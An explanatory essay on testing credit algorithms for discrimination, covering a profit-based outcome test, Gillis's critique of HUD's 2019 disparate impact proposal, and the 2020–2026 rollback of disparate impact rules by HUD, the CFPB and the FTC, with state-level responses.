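The authors' profit-based test compares returns across groups and needs no list of controls. They applied it to 79,251 three-year personal loans that the platform made in 2019. The annual return was 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It was 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. The platform had no record of race or gender, so it estimated them from borrowers' names and, for race, where they lived.

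Comparing default rates would be a simpler test, but these can differ between groups even when a lender treats everyone alike. Suppose a lender judges risk perfectly and accepts everyone whose risk of default is below 10%. If most borrowers in one group have a 2% risk and most in another have a 9% risk, the second group will default more often even though both faced the same standard. Comparing profits largely avoids this problem because riskier borrowers also pay more.

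The test assumes that a lender wants the same return on every loan. This one aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, but lower risk does not explain its lower profits from Black borrowers and men. Its target returns for both groups were among the highest, and it lost a larger share of the money it lent them. The platform would not share its risk score, so the researchers looked for the cause by training their own risk model on the platform's data. Without race or gender as inputs, the model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women.

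This is stronger evidence about pricing than Gillis's simulation because it uses real repayments. But equal risk is a debatable standard of fairness. Gillis objects that people who pose different risks should sometimes pay the same price. A lender could pass the test while charging women more for the effects of being underpaid. In the invented example, the whole 0.7-point gap would be acceptable under this standard if group B's losses were high enough to account for it.

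A regulator that wants to compare borrowers of equal risk also needs its own estimate of that risk. If it uses the lender's estimate, any lender that sets prices directly from predicted risk will pass automatically, even if the predictions are wrong. Comparing average profits solves that problem but can miss differential validity. A lender that can't tell safe borrowers from risky ones in one group might charge everyone in it the same price. If that price is right on average, the group's loans will earn the normal return, but its safest borrowers will pay too much and its riskiest too little.

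## What did Gillis object to in HUD's 2019 proposal, and what do the rules say now?

Gillis's outcome test works only if the regulator treats a gap in prices as a possible violation. In August 2019 HUD, which writes the Fair Housing Act rules, proposed letting lenders respond to such a gap by defending the inputs to their algorithms. HUD later dropped that defense, and federal agencies now oppose disparate impact liability altogether.

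### The rule HUD wanted to replace

HUD's 2013 rule followed the usual three steps of a disparate impact case. The plaintiff could challenge a practice that caused, or would "predictably" cause, a discriminatory effect. The lender then had to prove, without speculation, that the practice was necessary to achieve a substantial and legitimate interest. The word "predictably" suits Gillis's proposal because her test uses hypothetical borrowers to predict harm before anyone suffers it.

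Two years later the Supreme Court decided *Inclusive Communities*, a dispute over where Texas had awarded tax credits for low-income housing. By five votes to four, the Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, as eleven federal appeals courts had already held. But it required "robust causality" between a particular policy and a racial disparity, so that defendants would not be liable for disparities they did not create. It warned that without such safeguards, companies might adopt racial quotas.

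HUD (2019) said its proposal would bring the rule into line with that decision. A plaintiff would have had to allege at the outset that the policy was "arbitrary, artificial, and unnecessary", that it directly caused a significant disparity, that it harmed the group as a whole, and that the plaintiff's own injury followed directly from the disparity. The proposal dropped the word "predictably". The lender would no longer have had to prove that its policy was necessary, only to produce evidence that it served a valid interest. The plaintiff would then have had to prove that some other policy would work equally well without materially greater costs.

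### Three defenses for a lender with a model

The proposal also gave defendants three ways to defeat a claim about a model, such as an algorithm that assesses credit risk.

Under the first defense, the lender would disclose the material factors that made up the model's inputs and show that none relied in any material part on "substitutes or close proxies" for a protected characteristic. It would also have to show that the model predicted credit risk or something similar. HUD explained that this would let a lender "break down the model piece-by-piece" and show that no factor could have caused the disparity.

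The second defense applied when a recognized third party that sets industry standards produced, maintained or distributed the model. The lender would have to show this, and also that it had no say over the model's inputs and methods and used the model as intended. HUD reasoned that such a lender may not know what factors the model uses, and that a successful suit against the lender would remove the model from only one company, while a suit against the maker could fix it for the whole industry. The plaintiff could respond that the problem was the lender's own unusual use of the model.

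The third defense required a neutral expert to find that the model was statistically sound, that it predicted risk accurately, and that no factor relied materially on a close proxy. A plaintiff could challenge the expert's neutrality or the completeness of the analysis.

HUD said that companies had asked for a safe harbor for complicated models, and that such models could be an "invaluable tool" for extending credit to people who lacked it. It denied that it was creating a special exemption. But each of the three was a complete defense, so a lender that proved one would win however large the gap in its prices, and the case would never reach the question of whether a less discriminatory model was available.

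### Gillis's objections

Gillis credits HUD with one of the first attempts anywhere to write concrete rules on when an algorithm violates fair lending law. But in a footnote to *The Input Fallacy*, she calls the proposal "confused and contradictory" and says it reflects a lack of basic understanding of the technology. She mainly objects that it concentrates on how to scrutinize and justify a model's inputs. She also uses it as an example of trying to exclude proxies, which she thinks can't work while nobody agrees on what a proxy is.

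The proposal supports Gillis's criticism on proxies. The text of the rule refers to "close proxies", but in its explanation HUD said that a plaintiff could defeat the first defense by showing that a factor was correlated with a protected class. If correlation were enough, the defense would almost never succeed, since most traditional inputs correlate with race to some degree. If the factor had to be a close proxy, the defense's success would depend on how close is too close. HUD invited comments on whether to define some of its terms, and its examples included "algorithmic model" and "material part" but not "close proxy".

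HUD itself used the phrase "piece-by-piece," and that approach conflicts with Gillis's argument that inputs work in combination. A lender could show that each of forty ordinary mortgage variables helps to predict default and that none is a close proxy for race, even though the forty together predict race quite well. An input in a random forest also has no single fixed effect. A tree may use income only for borrowers whose debts exceed some threshold, so the effect of income depends on the borrower's debts. Some methods divide a prediction among its inputs, but different methods can assign different shares when inputs overlap.

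HUD's account of causation is also confused. HUD said that a successful defense would show there was no robust causal link between the use of the model and the disparity. But an input such as income can be accurate and predictive, and not a proxy for anything, and still produce a large gap. If the model alone sets the prices, it causes whatever gap those prices contain. At most, the first defense shows that the lender had a good reason for using its inputs, which is a justification and belongs to the second step of a case. Gillis cites an article by Lorena Rodriguez arguing that the proposal was inconsistent with *Inclusive Communities*, the decision HUD said it was following.

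The vendor defense has a different weakness, which is that a model's maker can't always fix a gap for the whole industry. The same model may produce a wide gap at one lender and almost none at another, depending on who applies. HUD was right that a lender may be unable to explain a model it did not build, but an outcome test would not require the lender to explain it.

Another clause would have hindered outcome testing more directly. It stated that nothing in HUD's fair housing rules "requires or encourages" companies to collect data on race or other protected characteristics, and that not collecting the data could not count against a company. The clause would have mattered less for mortgage lenders, who must collect such data anyway, than for landlords or insurers.

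### What became of HUD's rule

HUD's final rule, published on September 24, 2020, left out the three defenses for models. According to Gillis, HUD said it expected the law on algorithms to develop further.

The final rule did contain a more general defense for any policy meant to predict an outcome. HUD's example was a lender that rejects members of a protected group more often than other applicants. If the lender's standard is unfairly strict for that group, the members it accepts should default less often than similar borrowers from outside the group. The lender could therefore defend itself by showing that the members it accepted defaulted at least as often as those borrowers. This defense is at least based on results, but default rates don't reliably show whether a lender holds everyone to the same standard. A lender also can't use it until its borrowers have had time to default.

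A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the rule in October 2020, before it took effect, and in 2023 HUD restored the 2013 approach. The 2023 rule includes the word "predictably" again but has no specific test for algorithms.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allowed. On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed removing its disparate impact rule entirely, which would leave courts to work out the doctrine from the statute and earlier cases. In a September 17 statement from the National Fair Housing Alliance, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, Smith (2026) still described the administration as moving to eliminate the standard. That suggests the process was not yet complete, though the statement was about civil rights enforcement in general, not only HUD's rule.

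### The CFPB drops the effects test

The CFPB has gone further. On April 22, 2026, it issued a rule, effective July 21, stating that ECOA does not authorize disparate impact claims. Gillis notes that the CFPB had already announced in May 2018, during the first Trump administration, that it would reexamine the doctrine.

The CFPB's main argument is about ECOA's wording. The statute makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and other listed grounds. When the Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims under other statutes, it has usually pointed to a phrase about consequences. In *Inclusive Communities* that phrase was "otherwise make unavailable", from the part of the Fair Housing Act on sales and rentals. ECOA has no similar phrase. The argument predates the present administration. Gillis cites a 2006 article in which Peter Cubita and Michelle Hartmann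 were already skeptical for similar reasons.

Defenders of the effects test reply that Congress meant ECOA to include it. Gillis quotes a passage from 1976 in which the Federal Reserve, then writing the ECOA rules, said that Congress intended courts to apply the "effects test" from employment cases to credit. The wording of the Fair Housing Act also helps their case. Its section on lending, like ECOA, forbids lenders to "discriminate" and doesn't contain the phrase "otherwise make unavailable". In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court observed that it had read similar language in another law to cover disparate impact. But the Court also relied on the history of the Fair Housing Act, which Congress amended in 1988 knowing that appeals courts had accepted such claims. The defenders seem to have the stronger argument about the word "discriminate", but a court that gives little weight to what Congress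 said outside the statute could still side with the CFPB.

At least two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed one on October 29 in the federal district court in Massachusetts, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360 reported it as the second in *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The plaintiffs want the court to stop three changes: the end of disparate impact liability, a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and new limits on special credit programs for disadvantaged groups.

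Rouzer supports the argument with figures on outcomes. In 2023, for instance, lenders denied mortgages to applicants of color more often than to white applicants, even after accounting for credit score, income and loan size. Such comparisons suggest that the problem persists, but they don't identify a lender or a policy, as a disparate impact case must, and they don't show whether an algorithm was responsible.

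A victory for the plaintiffs may come too late for some borrowers. ECOA protects a lender that follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender sued over a price gap that arose while the rule was in force would probably raise that defense. But courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so a judge hearing an ECOA claim can decide independently what the law means.

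The rule also makes proxies more important. When the CFPB proposed the change in November 2025, it said that a lender would still violate ECOA if it used a neutral-looking criterion as a proxy, intending to help or harm a protected group. Anyone challenging an algorithm must now show that a criterion is a proxy, which Gillis thinks nobody can determine, and also prove that the lender intended to use it that way.

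Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, has stopped enforcing disparate impact claims. Berry (2026) reported the change on August 7 in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

### What outcome testing can still rest on

For mortgages, the strongest remaining basis for a disparate-impact claim is the Supreme Court's decision in *Inclusive Communities*. HUD acknowledged in 2019 that the Court had mentioned the 2013 rule but had not relied on it. HUD therefore cannot eliminate the claim by removing the rule; only Congress or the Court can eliminate it. The Fair Housing Act does not cover car loans, credit cards or most personal loans, so under the CFPB's reading those borrowers have no federal protection against disparate impact.

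Private plaintiffs are a poor substitute for the regulator in Gillis's proposal. They can't demand to run a lender's model before launch, and afterward they usually can't see it until they get past the first stage of a lawsuit. They also have to identify the policy that causes the gap. The natural candidate is the whole pricing rule, since nothing else sets the price. Employment law explicitly allows plaintiffs to challenge a whole decision process when its parts can't be separated for analysis. The Fair Housing Act has no such provision, and HUD said in 2019 that plaintiffs could not just point to a program as a whole without explaining how the program itself, rather than some part of it, caused the disparity. An outcome test could help them explain this, because it examines the whole rule.

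*Inclusive Communities* also limits what a court could order after a lender fails a test. The Court said remedies should remove the offending practice by race-neutral means, and it warned that racial targets might raise constitutional questions. A court could probably order a lender to replace its model with a less discriminatory one. An order to keep the gap between Black and white borrowers below a fixed number would be much riskier.

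State law is the other main basis for disparate-impact claims, and a borrower's protection now depends much more on where the borrower lives. Smith reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 affirming that federal and state civil rights protections, including those in lending, remain enforceable and that they will keep enforcing them. California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, which covers home loans, recognizes claims based on discriminatory effect regardless of intent. States can also act on other kinds of credit. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and that one input, the average default rate at an applicant's college, had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The settlement required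 Earnest to test its models in future. The state still singled out an input, but it also faulted Earnest for not testing, which is close to what Gillis wants.

Finally, Gillis argues that disparate treatment cases also need evidence of outcomes. Historically they did not, because it was enough to ask whether the lender had considered a protected characteristic. When a model can infer a trait that the lender left out, checking the list of inputs is no longer enough to tell whether that trait was considered.

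Compliance with ECOA's rules on age is hard to prove even when age is an open input. Gillis says a lender may use age in a statistically sound scoring system, but must treat applicants aged 62 or over at least as favorably as younger ones. She doubts that a lender could ever prove this by inspecting a machine-learning model, because nobody sets the weight on age in advance and the weight the model learns may not reflect age's true contribution. A regulator could learn more by pricing the same applicants twice and changing only their age. If the model isn't given age and infers it from shopping records, that test won't work, and the regulator would have to compare similarly situated older and younger applicants.

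Even a clear result might not prove disparate treatment. Gillis points out that lawyers disagree about what discriminatory intent means. If it means sorting people by a protected characteristic, then evidence that a model charges people more for being old is central to the case. If it means a motive such as hostility, a model can't have one, and the plaintiff has to look for it in the people who built the model or chose to keep it. A test result in the lender's files would show that those people knew about the price gap, but not that they wanted it.
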